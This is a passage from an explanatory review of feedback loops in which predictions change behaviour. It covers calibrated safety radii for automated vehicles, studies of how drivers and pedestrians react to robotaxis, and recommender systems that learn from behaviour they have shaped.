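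Losing coverage does not necessarily make the car less safe. The car in that first version had to stay at least 0.8 away from the pedestrian, so with a radius of 0.54 it plans to stay at least 1.34 from her predicted position. Suppose the car is exactly that far away and she ends up 0.78 from the predicted position, which counts as a miss whichever direction she moved. If she moved directly away from the car, they are 2.12 apart and she is safer than planned. If she moved directly towards it, they are only 0.56 apart, which is less than the required 0.8.

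In this simulation the force always pushes the pedestrian away from the car, so many misses should be harmless. Some may not be, because the car could push her one way and later drive that way itself. The collapse in coverage therefore shows that the stated uncertainty was wrong, but it isn't evidence of a similar rise in dangerous encounters.

A test with simulated quadcopters showed this even more clearly. The gain was 0.6, but safety was 100% under every update rule, even those without a margin, because changing the radius barely affected the other aircraft's behavior. The test therefore can't show whether the margin was necessary. The effect can be small despite that gain because the gain multiplies two worst cases that may not occur in the same encounter: the strongest reaction to a change of plan and the largest change of plan for a change of radius. The convergence theorem also doesn't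 cover this test, since the gain is more than one third.

### One calibration, too cautious and too confident

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly. They set each new radius to a weighted average of the old radius and the newly measured one, with weight γ on the measured one, and add no margin for the next reaction. With γ = 0.8, an old radius of 2 and a measured radius of 0.6 give a new radius of 0.88.

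When the radius shrinks, this is the same formula as before, and a gain of 0.2 corresponds to γ = 0.83. When the radius has to grow, averaging sets it below what the current driving requires, while the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues sets it above. For example, if the old radius is 0.6 and the current driving requires 0.8, averaging with γ = 0.8 gives 0.76 and the other method gives 0.85. Because averaging can leave the radius too small, Binny and Dixit claim safety only at the fixed point, not in the rounds before it.

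In their simulations, two or three vehicles start on a circle and try to reach goals near the opposite side. All the vehicles plan to avoid one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle uses calibrated radii, while in the three-vehicle test all of them do. The one-off method calibrates once on 1,000 runs, and the iterative methods split the same number of runs across four rounds. One iterative method also retrains the predictor each round. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

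| Vehicles and method | Misses (allowed) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no radius | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two, one-off calibration | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, iterative | 12.35% (15%) | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, iterative with retraining | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, no radius | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, one-off calibration | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, iterative | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
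| Three, iterative with retraining | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, one-off calibration produced radii that were far too large. They prevented every collision in the test, but the vehicle took long detours and sometimes deadlocked. With three vehicles, the radii were far too small. A developer who knew only that other vehicles would react could not have predicted whether the radii needed to be larger or smaller.

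The difference may come from how far the vehicles strayed from their direct paths. With two vehicles, the other one strayed less when the first kept its distance (0.08 on average, compared with 0.12 without radii), so it was probably easier to predict than during calibration. With three, each vehicle was avoiding two others that had also become cautious, and the other vehicles' average deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.72. The predictor's training data contained no detours that wide.

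The three-vehicle results again show that coverage and safety can be only loosely connected. The one-off radii missed four times as often as allowed, but only 2.3% of cases ended in a collision, which is still more than with either iterative method.

Some results went against the iterative method. With three vehicles and no retraining, it still missed slightly more often than the 10% allowed. Its success rate was one point below one-off calibration's, and its vehicles strayed further from their direct paths and took 13.3 seconds on average instead of 11.0. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.6%" in success is the increase from 88.5% to 97%, so it applies to the version that also retrains the predictor. With two vehicles, both iterative methods had more collisions than one-off calibration, although the rates of 0.5% and 1.5% represent only one and three of the 200 test runs.

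Earlier rounds could be much worse than the last one. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the first calibrated round had no collisions. The second had smaller radii, and collisions rose to 6.5% and misses to 16.6%. By the fourth round, collisions had fallen to 0.5%. With three vehicles and retraining, the first round had a 71% miss rate and a 5.8% collision rate. Such rounds use only computing time in a simulator, but on a street they would risk real collisions.

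### A fixed point that repels

Binny and Dixit prove that their method converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. The first is how much the radius changes when the vehicles' paths change, and the second is how much the paths change when the radius changes. This condition adapts the one that Perdomo and colleagues proved for repeated retraining.

With three vehicles and no retraining, the procedure met its stopping rule after about four rounds, but the radii did not stay at the fixed point. When the team let the procedure continue, the radii began to oscillate and moved further apart, with larger swings when γ was large. The second round performed better than the later ones, and many of the radii kept returning to values near those of that round. Binny and Dixit take this as a possible sign of a fixed point there.

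The radius can move away from a fixed point if people or vehicles overreact. Suppose that raising the radius by 10 centimetres reduces the radius calculated from the next data by 15 centimetres. With γ = 0.9, a radius that is 10 centimetres too large is followed by one that is 12.5 centimetres too small, then one about 16 centimetres too large, and the errors keep growing. With γ = 0.2, the error would shrink from 10 centimetres to 5 and then to 2.5. More smoothing (a smaller γ) can help, but it also slows the correction of a radius that is dangerously small.

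Checking only whether the radius has stopped changing can't show whether a fixed point is stable. Running a few more rounds can, as it did here. Stopping early isn't necessarily wrong, but, as with a lender that keeps its current model, the radius is valid only if fresh data from driving with that radius confirm it.

### Do small changes have small effects?

The convergence proofs and the safety margin assume that behavior changes smoothly. This is questionable for pedestrians, who often choose between two distinct actions, such as crossing the road or waiting at the kerb. If a slightly slower car makes a pedestrian cross instead of wait, a tiny change in the car's controls changes the pedestrian's path by several metres, and there is no useful limit on the size of the reaction.

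A small change in the radius can also make the planner jump to a different plan. A car may pass in front of a pedestrian when the radius is 0.80 metres but wait behind her when it is 0.81. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a smooth planner for problems that are convex and have a single best plan, but collision-avoidance rules generally aren't convex, as Huang and colleagues note about their own planner. A slower method that doesn't need these conditions is to try candidate radii, compute the plan for each, and accept a radius only if it covers the pedestrian's reaction to that plan. This method handles jumps in the car's plan but still needs a limit on jumps in the pedestrian's reaction.

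Binny and Dixit also assume that the radius changes smoothly with the distribution of paths, and argue that its sensitivity is at most 1 under mild conditions. That is true if every prediction error moves by a limited amount, but their theorem measures change by the average movement. Suppose 90.5% of pedestrians walk on, with an error of 0.2 metres, and 9.5% step into the road, with an error of 2 metres. The 90% radius is 0.2 metres. If one more pedestrian in a hundred steps into the road, the average error rises by 1.8 centimetres but the 90% radius rises by 1.8 metres, so the sensitivity is 100.

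Even when reactions are smooth, a provable limit on them may be too loose to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate such a limit by adding up the possible effects step by step, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose positions update every tenth of a second, and a pedestrian changes her speed by up to 1 metre per second for each metre of change in her distance from the car. If the car changes its speed by 1 metre per second, the limit on how far her path can move is 1.6 metres within one second, 11.5 metres within two and 582 metres within five.

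They therefore suggest estimating the sensitivities by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change observed. The confidence in the guarantee must then also account for errors in this estimate. In the first version of the paper, the estimated gain in the car–pedestrian simulation sometimes violated the condition κ < 1, and the team treated the gain as a parameter to tune for better performance. Because they chose the gain this way, the good coverage in the simulation is an empirical result and does not follow from the theorem.

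Even estimating the sensitivity is hard on a real street, because it compares how one person, with the same intentions, would respond to two ways of driving. A simulator can replay the same random numbers with a different plan, but a real pedestrian crosses in front of only one version of the car. Engineers could compare the average responses of two groups of pedestrians, but similar averages can hide large individual reactions in opposite directions. To measure the effect of small radii, the car would also have to use them before anyone knew they were safe.

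These problems are smaller when the others are robots from the same team, because engineers can derive limits on the robots' reactions from their software, which nobody can do for pedestrians. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the margin to groups of robots that carry a load, keep a formation or track a target together. The guarantee covers a whole mission and can allow for some failures, for example by requiring that at least four of five robots keep their tracking errors within bounds. It applies after each update of the margins, whereas Binny and Dixit's approach, as Cherenson and Panagou point out, establishes only convergence to a fixed point.

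### Who the simulated people are

Huang and colleagues simulate their crowds with ORCA, an algorithm that computes collision-free velocities for everyone in the scene. They argue that ORCA is a reasonable substitute for real pedestrians because robots trained in such crowds have worked in the real world without further adjustment. That is some evidence that the robots learned to navigate, but it doesn't show that prediction errors in simulation are as large as real ones, and the safety radius depends on their size.

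The other interactive tests make similar choices. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation, the pedestrian flees according to a formula, and in Binny and Dixit's, all the vehicles run planners designed to avoid collisions. These reactions tend to increase the distance between the parties, which makes a wrong radius less dangerous than it could be. But if a car's caution encourages someone to step out in front of it, a larger radius causes the encounter it was meant to prevent. None of the three simulations includes a person who reacts this way.

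## How drivers and pedestrians behave around real automated vehicles

In the simulations above, people move away from a vehicle because a formula or a planner makes them. Real drivers and pedestrians might ignore an automated car or take advantage of its caution. Researchers have looked for such reactions in recordings of automated cars on public roads, where nobody controls the surrounding traffic. They have also run field tests and driving-simulator experiments, in which they can make two cars drive identically and change only what participants believe about them.

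Most of the driver studies measure either headway (the time or distance to the car ahead) or the gap a driver accepts when moving into another car's path.

### Why half a second matters

As an invented example, suppose the gaps that drivers accept in front of ordinary cars follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. Only 5% of gaps are shorter than 3.36 seconds, so an engineer might design the planner to assume that 95% of gaps will be at least that long. If drivers accept gaps half a second shorter in front of an automated car, about 13% will be shorter than 3.36 seconds. The frequency of even shorter gaps increases by a larger factor. Gaps under 2.67 seconds go from 1% to 3.4%, and gaps under 1.91 seconds from 0.1% to 0.5%.

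The calculation assumes that the standard deviation stays the same. If it fell from 1 second to 0.7 along with the average, the share of gaps below 3.36 seconds would still be about 5%. If a study reports only a shorter average gap, an engineer can't tell from it whether the dangerous gaps have become more common.

### Cutting in front of Waymo cars

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings released by the robotaxi company Waymo to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among cases at similar speeds, the difference was almost as large (7.51 metres against 9.25).

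However, only 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymo cars were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. Gaps between 5 and 10 metres made up 58.9% and 37.4% respectively. An engineer who set a 5-metre limit using data from ordinary traffic would thus have seen fewer violations than expected, even though the typical gap had shrunk by a fifth. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, which is the size of the change in the median, but the figures for the shortest gaps give less support for that.

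It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from drivers changing their behavior. Cars that cut in front of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, while those that cut in front of a human driver were typically 3.8 km/h faster. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to make room. But a driver who is pulling away also needs less room, and in 91% of these cases the gap was not closing when the car entered the lane. The researchers acknowledge that the recordings do not show drivers' intentions, and that the long gap the Waymo car usually leaves ahead of itself may influence the result.

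Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo collection for *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. Because the collection also contains inaccuracies, they present their work as a demonstration of a method rather than a source of firm conclusions about traffic.

### Following an automated car

Human drivers also seem to follow automated cars slightly more closely. Wen and colleagues analyzed Waymo recordings and found a headway of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones, as cited in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026). *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* compared recordings from Lyft's automated cars with older traffic data and found that headways behind the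 automated cars were shorter and less variable.

*Beyond behavioural change* examined three other explanations for such results, again with Lyft data. The recordings may have caught the two kinds of car in different traffic conditions. Automated cars may also vary their driving less than human drivers do, or differ from them in other ways. For example, a driver can safely follow a car more closely if it holds a steady speed, whatever she thinks of automation. Each explanation accounted for part of the shorter headways.

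A simulator experiment shows how the data can change while drivers' habits stay the same. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive on a virtual motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the generated traffic. As the share of trucks rose, the proportion of following time that people spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because people kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level, and the time they spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%. A developer can correct for such a change by reweighting old records to match the new mix of vehicles.

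### Who waits at a junction

At an all-way stop, drivers have to work out who goes first. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, found about 2,600 such encounters in Waymo and Lyft recordings. For each one they measured the time between the first car leaving the point where the two paths meet and the second car arriving there. The averages, in seconds, were:

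| Who went first, who went second | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 4.08 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| Automated, human | 3.83 | 3.43 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Human, automated | 5.33 | 4.73 | 7.35 | 7.08 |

Human drivers arrived sooner after an automated car than after another human, by between 0.25 and 1.3 seconds. The difference is clear in the Lyft data. In the Waymo data, the difference for crossing could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and whether the difference for merging is significant depends on the statistical test. Drivers who went second behind an automated car also needed to brake harder to avoid a collision. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that these drivers slowed down late because they could not tell whether the automated car was yielding. If so, they were reacting to hesitant driving and might react the same way to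 a hesitant human.

Automated cars that went second, especially Lyft's, waited much longer than people did. The Lyft cars also needed to brake harder than the Waymo cars (0.65 against 0.39 m/s² when crossing). Rahmani and colleagues infer from this that people were more willing to force a Lyft car to yield. But humans who went second behind another human in the Lyft data needed 0.61 m/s², about as much as the Lyft cars, which makes the inference less convincing. The Lyft recordings also all come from Palo Alto, while Waymo's come from six cities, so local habits may explain part of the difference between the companies.

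### What people believe about the car

Researchers have to hold the driving constant to separate a reaction to automation from a reaction to cautious driving. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) did this on a quiet road in the Netherlands. The same professional drove the same Toyota Prius in every run, but in some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. Eighteen men sat in their own parked cars while it approached at 40 km/h, and each lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. They indicated significantly smaller gaps when the Prius carried the sensor and sticker.

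Before the last three "self-driving" runs, some participants read that the car drove very safely and predicted other people's behavior accurately. Their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average fell only from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. No participant actually pulled out, and each group had only eight or nine men. The groups' averages also differed by 2.1 seconds before they read the descriptions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

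The men's headways behind the Prius did not differ significantly between the two disguises (p = 0.72), although GPS errors of about 4 metres could have hidden a small change. Soni and colleagues point out that a following driver controls the distance himself, whereas a driver who pulls out relies on the other car to brake. On that view, people take more risks only where they expect the automated car to compensate. The overtaking results fit this view, since participants who had read the favorable description returned to their lane 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had no information.

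*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) offers a different explanation for the conflicting results in this field. It argues that experiments found smaller gaps only when they told participants how the automated car would behave. In the paper's own simulator experiment, 30 people decided whether to overtake a slow car while another car approached in the opposite lane. The same program drove the oncoming car in both sessions, but in one session participants believed that the experimenter was driving it from a second steering wheel.

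Across 3,438 decisions, participants overtook about equally often in both sessions (p = 0.29). The estimates are compatible with anything from about 9 percentage points less overtaking to 3 points more when participants thought the oncoming car was automated. This is fairly good evidence against a large increase in risk-taking in this situation.

But advance information can't fully explain the Dutch result, because Soni and colleagues found smaller gaps even in the runs before participants had read anything about the car's behavior (p = 0.001). However, the participants had already seen pictures of the "self-driving" version and learned how to recognise it, so they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

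### Looks and driving style

Reddy and colleagues varied the lead car's appearance and driving style in a simulator with 47 drivers. When the car looked automated but the traffic drove in a human style, people stopped about 1.5 metres closer to it. The cautious automated style had no clear effect by itself. Real robotaxis combine an automated look with an automated style, and the estimated interaction between the two offsets nearly all of the reduction in stopping distance. That estimate is uncertain (p ≈ 0.15), so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stop closer to a robotaxi.

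People can also react to automated cars they do not recognise as automated. Reddy and colleagues describe a simulator study by de Zwart and colleagues in which the automated cars looked ordinary but kept shorter headways than human drivers. Participants' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated cars to 1.70 when half the cars were automated and 1.35 when all were. In another simulator study, by Aramrattana and colleagues, the automated cars were also unrecognisable but kept longer gaps than human drivers. Participants' headways rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main road but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds near on-ramps, possibly because traffic was heavier there.

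A company could therefore reduce reactions to the label by making its cars look ordinary, but people would still react to how the cars drive.

The average can also stay the same while individuals change a great deal. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues, also reviewed by Reddy's team, people who believed in the technology followed a recognisable automated car more closely, and sceptics stayed further back. Neither group changed its headway when the car was unrecognisable. If a population contained equal numbers of both, the average headway might not change, but headways would vary more, and a prediction interval based on ordinary traffic would be too narrow. Soni and colleagues found a similar split among men, half of whom followed the "self-driving" Prius at longer headways than the ordinary one and half at shorter headways. Mohammad and colleagues' overall result was null, but they also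 found large differences between individuals.

### Pedestrians

The evidence on pedestrians is more limited. According to *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020), one real-world study with a hidden human driver found that pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing in front of a seemingly automated car. Two others found that people crossed much as they did in front of ordinary cars. The vehicles in these studies moved slowly for safety reasons, so the results may not apply to a car approaching at 50 km/h.

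Virtual reality studies can use higher vehicle speeds because nobody can get hurt. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* found that participants' past crossing habits did not significantly predict how they behaved on a virtual four-lane road without a marked crossing.

That 2023 study attributes participants' behavior mainly to their experience with the automated cars during the experiment. If this also holds on real streets, recordings of people crossing in front of ordinary cars are a poor basis for predicting how they will behave around robotaxis, and their behavior may keep changing as they gain experience.

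### Learning over repeated encounters

Stories from cities with robotaxis suggest that other drivers exploit the cars, but these stories are hard to interpret. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger complained that the car kept letting others go first. Another described robotaxis in Wuhan "braking hard all the time when other cars change lanes or overtake". This passenger thought it happened because drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield to anyone and the robotaxi follows the rules more strictly than they do. If so, the robotaxi brakes hard because of how it drives in ordinary Wuhan traffic, and other drivers may not have changed their behavior around it.

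The road recordings are short clips of unidentified people, so they cannot show whether a driver who cuts in has encountered many robotaxis or none, or whether she cut in on purpose. The analyses above also don't compare traffic before and after an operator made its cars more assertive.

Alhuraish and colleagues cite Adam Millard-Ball's argument that if automated cars always yield, everyone else does best by going first. In contrast, when Chung and colleagues simulated repeated encounters using drivers' payoffs estimated from the Waymo lane changes, cooperation increased over time whatever the share of automated cars. Nobody has yet checked that result against real drivers over months.

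Experiments with people last minutes or hours. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people repeatedly met a simulated autonomous car designed to influence their driving. Online participants learned to ignore it, and in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. Participants may also have become better at using the simulator, as the paper acknowledges. Reddy and colleagues measured such a practice effect. Their participants stopped 2.1 to 2.8 metres closer to the car ahead in their second and fourth drives than in their first, whatever kind of car it was. This change was larger than the effect of making the car look automated.

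Simulator experiments can also miss what drivers learn from real automated vehicles. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that most experiments with drivers use pre-programmed cars that do not react to the participant. Participants therefore can't learn from these cars that an automated vehicle will give way when they push in front of it. Mohammad and colleagues' experiment used an oncoming car of this type, so its null result concerns people's initial beliefs about automation and provides little evidence about what they would learn from a month of commuting among robotaxis.

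### A study that could measure adaptation

Soni and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues both call for longer studies. To measure adaptation over months, researchers could recruit several hundred drivers before a robotaxi service reaches their city and fit sensors to their cars. The sensors would record every gap that each driver accepts or rejects in front of both robotaxis and ordinary cars. Researchers would need the rejected gaps because a robotaxi that leaves more room also changes which gaps are available. If the operator then started service in different districts in random order, drivers in districts without service would show how much behavior was changing for other reasons.

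Following the same people is worthwhile because drivers differ so much. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes, and comparing each driver with her own earlier behavior removes most of that. To separate the effect of the label from that of the driving style, the researchers could add human-driven cars with dummy sensors, as Soni and colleagues did, and have some driven cautiously and others normally. The operator would have to log every software update, since an update that makes the robotaxis more assertive might change how people react to them.

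In the invented example, detecting a half-second fall in the mean gap would take about 63 independent gaps before the launch and 63 after, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a second would take about 1,600 in each period. That smaller fall would raise the share of gaps under 3.36 seconds from 5% to about 6%, and detecting this rise directly would take about 6,600 in each period. Gaps from the same driver tend to be similar, so the real study would need a different and probably larger number, depending on how many gaps each driver contributes.

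## Recommender systems that learn from behaviour they have shaped

A platform that recommends videos or songs can observe the same people for years, which was not possible in the studies of drivers. It also keeps retraining its recommender system on their responses, so its earlier recommendations influence its later estimates. Four feedback loops can make these estimates wrong. The table shows how each could affect a video with a recorded click rate of 10%.

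| Feedback loop | Why the recorded 10% may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system observes only what it shows | It showed the video mainly to fans, and other people would click less often |
| Exposure changes tastes | After weeks of similar videos, viewers have grown fonder of them, or tired of them |
| Users click strategically | Viewers still enjoy the video but avoid clicking on it, to keep similar ones out of their feeds |
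| Creators change what they produce | Other creators have copied the video's style, so it no longer stands out |

In one feedback loop, the recommender collects data only on the items it shows. This selection biases the data even if nobody changes their behaviour, just as a lender has no repayment data on the applicants it rejects. The other three loops are performative shifts, because people change their tastes, clicks or products in response to the system.

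### How a precise click rate becomes wrong

Suppose a system has shown a video 10,000 times and users clicked on it 1,000 times. The standard error of the click rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. Users then learn that a click fills their feed with similar videos, and the true rate falls to 7%, ten standard errors below the estimate.

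If the system pools old and new data, it corrects this error slowly. After 10,000 new showings, the pooled rate is about 8.5%, with an interval from 8.1% to 8.9%. After 90,000 new showings, it is 7.3%, and the interval, 7.1% to 7.5%, still excludes the true rate of 7%. Because the interval narrows as the estimate falls, it typically takes about 350,000 new showings before the interval includes the true rate.

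Many recommender systems deliberately try out items whose appeal is uncertain. Upper-confidence methods add a bonus to each item's recorded click rate, larger for items shown less often, and recommend the item with the highest total. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible click rate for each item and recommends the item with the highest draw. In their standard forms, both methods treat an item that has been shown many times as well understood. They therefore carry over the error in the interval and explore the items with the longest records least, even if users' behaviour has changed since the system collected those records.

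Suppose a rival video has 900 clicks from 10,000 showings and its click rate is still 9%. Thompson sampling will select the first video about 99% of the time, although users now click on it only 7% of the time. The first video's pooled rate will fall to 9% only after about 5,000 more showings.

That mistake eventually corrects itself because each showing adds new data, but underestimates can last much longer. Suppose users deliberately avoided clicking on another video, leaving it with 700 clicks from 10,000 showings. The platform then limits repetition, and users would now click on the video 12% of the time. If the best alternative has a recorded rate of 10%, also from 10,000 showings, Thompson sampling will pick the underrated video less than once in a trillion choices.

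Upper-confidence methods return to neglected items sooner, because the bonus grows slowly with the total number of recommendations. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a version with the bonus √(2 ln f(t)/n), where n is the number of times the item has appeared, t is the number of rounds so far and f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². With this bonus, a system that makes one recommendation per round and has made 100,000 would show the 10% alternative about 33,000 more times before trying the underrated video again. Discarding old data would help with videos that the system still shows, but a video it has stopped showing produces no new data.

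### Selection when tastes are fixed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated the effect of selection by simulating 100 users with fixed preferences. Each round, every user chose one item, based partly on their own tastes and partly on how high the system ranked each item. They compared several common recommendation methods with random rankings and with ideal rankings based on users' true preferences.

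When the team trained each system only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal system, but the difference soon faded. When the team retrained in every round, the overlap kept growing under every method except random ranking. Users' enjoyment did not increase correspondingly, and those who enjoyed their choices least tended to overlap most with others.

This comparison doesn't show that the feedback loop caused the extra overlap, because a model that is too simple can also make people's choices more alike. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, isolated the loop by comparing two otherwise similar systems. One learned from responses to its own recommendations and the other from responses to randomly chosen items. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the system that learned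 from random items made recommendations that were more alike across users, so the loop had not caused the similarity there and may have reduced it. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop increased similarity.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The best recent field evidence comes from one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that the platform ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the system slightly raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It removed the boost for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

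The team compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. The boost raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use stayed higher for several weeks after it ended.

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because these users rarely had a chance to respond to such content, their records contained little evidence of their interest, and retraining did not change the rankings. The sleep reminders acted as forced exploration. Users responded well to the celebrities, and the system then recommended more videos of that kind.

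Random assignment shows that the boost caused the increase in use, but it is harder to establish why the increase lasted. Users may have liked celebrity content all along, which would mean the system's earlier estimates were wrong because of selection. Or the campaign may have created that preference, and the estimates were right until it began. Luo and colleagues favor the first explanation and support it with evidence on how feeds changed and which users responded most.

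The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the 2.18% is an average over the whole boosted group and the reminders caused all of it, the extra users who received one increased their use by about 13% of the average user's total. That is a lot for one short clip, even if later recommendations amplified its effect, so it would be useful to try to replicate the result on another platform.

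### When exposure changes tastes

Jiang and colleagues modelled users whose interests change with what they see. In their simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click adds a small amount δ to her interest, and a showing without a click subtracts δ. For items with a positive δ, clicks therefore strengthen her interest and showings without a click weaken it.

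Suppose an item starts with μ = 1 and has δ = 0.01. If the system shows it 500 times in a row, the click rate rises on average from 73% to over 99%. The average over all 500 showings is about 91%, with a 95% interval from 88% to 93%. This average understates the current click rate because it mixes the user's present taste with her earlier ones.

With 100 items and five recommendations per round, the simulated feeds quickly narrowed to five items under every method except random recommendation. They narrowed faster under a system that knew the user's current interests exactly than under upper-confidence methods or Thompson sampling. An accurate system can therefore change tastes more than an inaccurate one, because it is better at finding items the user will click on.

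Adding new items slowed the drift, but the number needed depended on the method. Upper-confidence exploration, which tries every new item first, almost stopped the drift when the number of items grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling had the same effect only when the number grew in proportion to time.

This loop can also be harmless. Jiang and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which each showing changes interest by kμ + b, where μ is the current level of interest. If k is positive, interest almost always grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, for example, it settles at 0.5 wherever it started. A negative k could describe a listener who tires of songs she hears too often.

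The simulation therefore shows what would happen if users reacted as assumed, and real users may react differently. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens which found that recommendations became less diverse over time. But they cite several studies with evidence against filter bubbles in online news, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

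Tastes build up over time, so a model of this loop must account for the history of deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a "stateful" setting.

### Users who click to steer their feeds

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their clicks when they believe a system is learning from them. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random throughout, and the researchers varied only what they told participants.

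Participants who learned that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for those who learned that it would give more weight to how long they listened. If a platform changed its public explanation from the first message to the second, its count of likes and dislikes could fall by 45% even if the music and listeners' tastes stayed the same.

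Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but that can't easily explain all the results. The listening-time group's instructions did not mention the like and dislike buttons, yet that group used them less than people who had received no explanation. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end used the buttons 3.6 more times, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, than people who thought they were helping to study the general public's taste.

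Explaining what the system was tracking had no significant effect on average listening time or early skips. A platform might therefore get more stable estimates from those measures, although expecting personal recommendations changed both.

The researchers also asked participants whether they steer recommendations outside the experiment. About 47% gave answers that ChatGPT classified as clear cases of doing so. One participant sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to hear more punk. The like rate understates enjoyment in the first case and overstates it in the second.

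These answers support the idea that users might click less to avoid a flooded feed, but nobody measured how much a real click rate fell for that reason. The experiment counted likes and dislikes together, lasted minutes and gave people explicit information that platforms rarely provide. Regular users of music apps responded more strongly than occasional users to the prospect of personal recommendations, which suggests that steering recommendations may be more common among people who have more to gain from it.

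Users may also try to influence other people's feeds. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised identities.

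Steering a recommender differs from gaming a loan decision because the platform may benefit too. In a stylised example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), the platform can't distinguish a user who clicks on everything she likes from someone who clicks on anything. If she clicks only on horror films, she gets a feed that suits her better and the platform gets more clicks, but her clicks then understate how much she enjoys other films.

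A rise in engagement can mislead a platform. Cen and colleagues point out that users may click "like" more often under a new algorithm because they dislike its suggestions and are trying to change them.

A platform can't tell from clicks alone whether users are tired of a kind of video or are avoiding it strategically. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models the strategic case, in which users adjust their actions while their preferences stay fixed. Suppose the click rate on these videos has fallen from 10% to 7%. The platform could test which is happening by telling a random group of users, truthfully, that the system will ignore their clicks for the next hour. If their click rate returns to 10%, they were probably holding back. If it stays at 7%, their tastes have probably changed.

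### Creators who adapt after the launch

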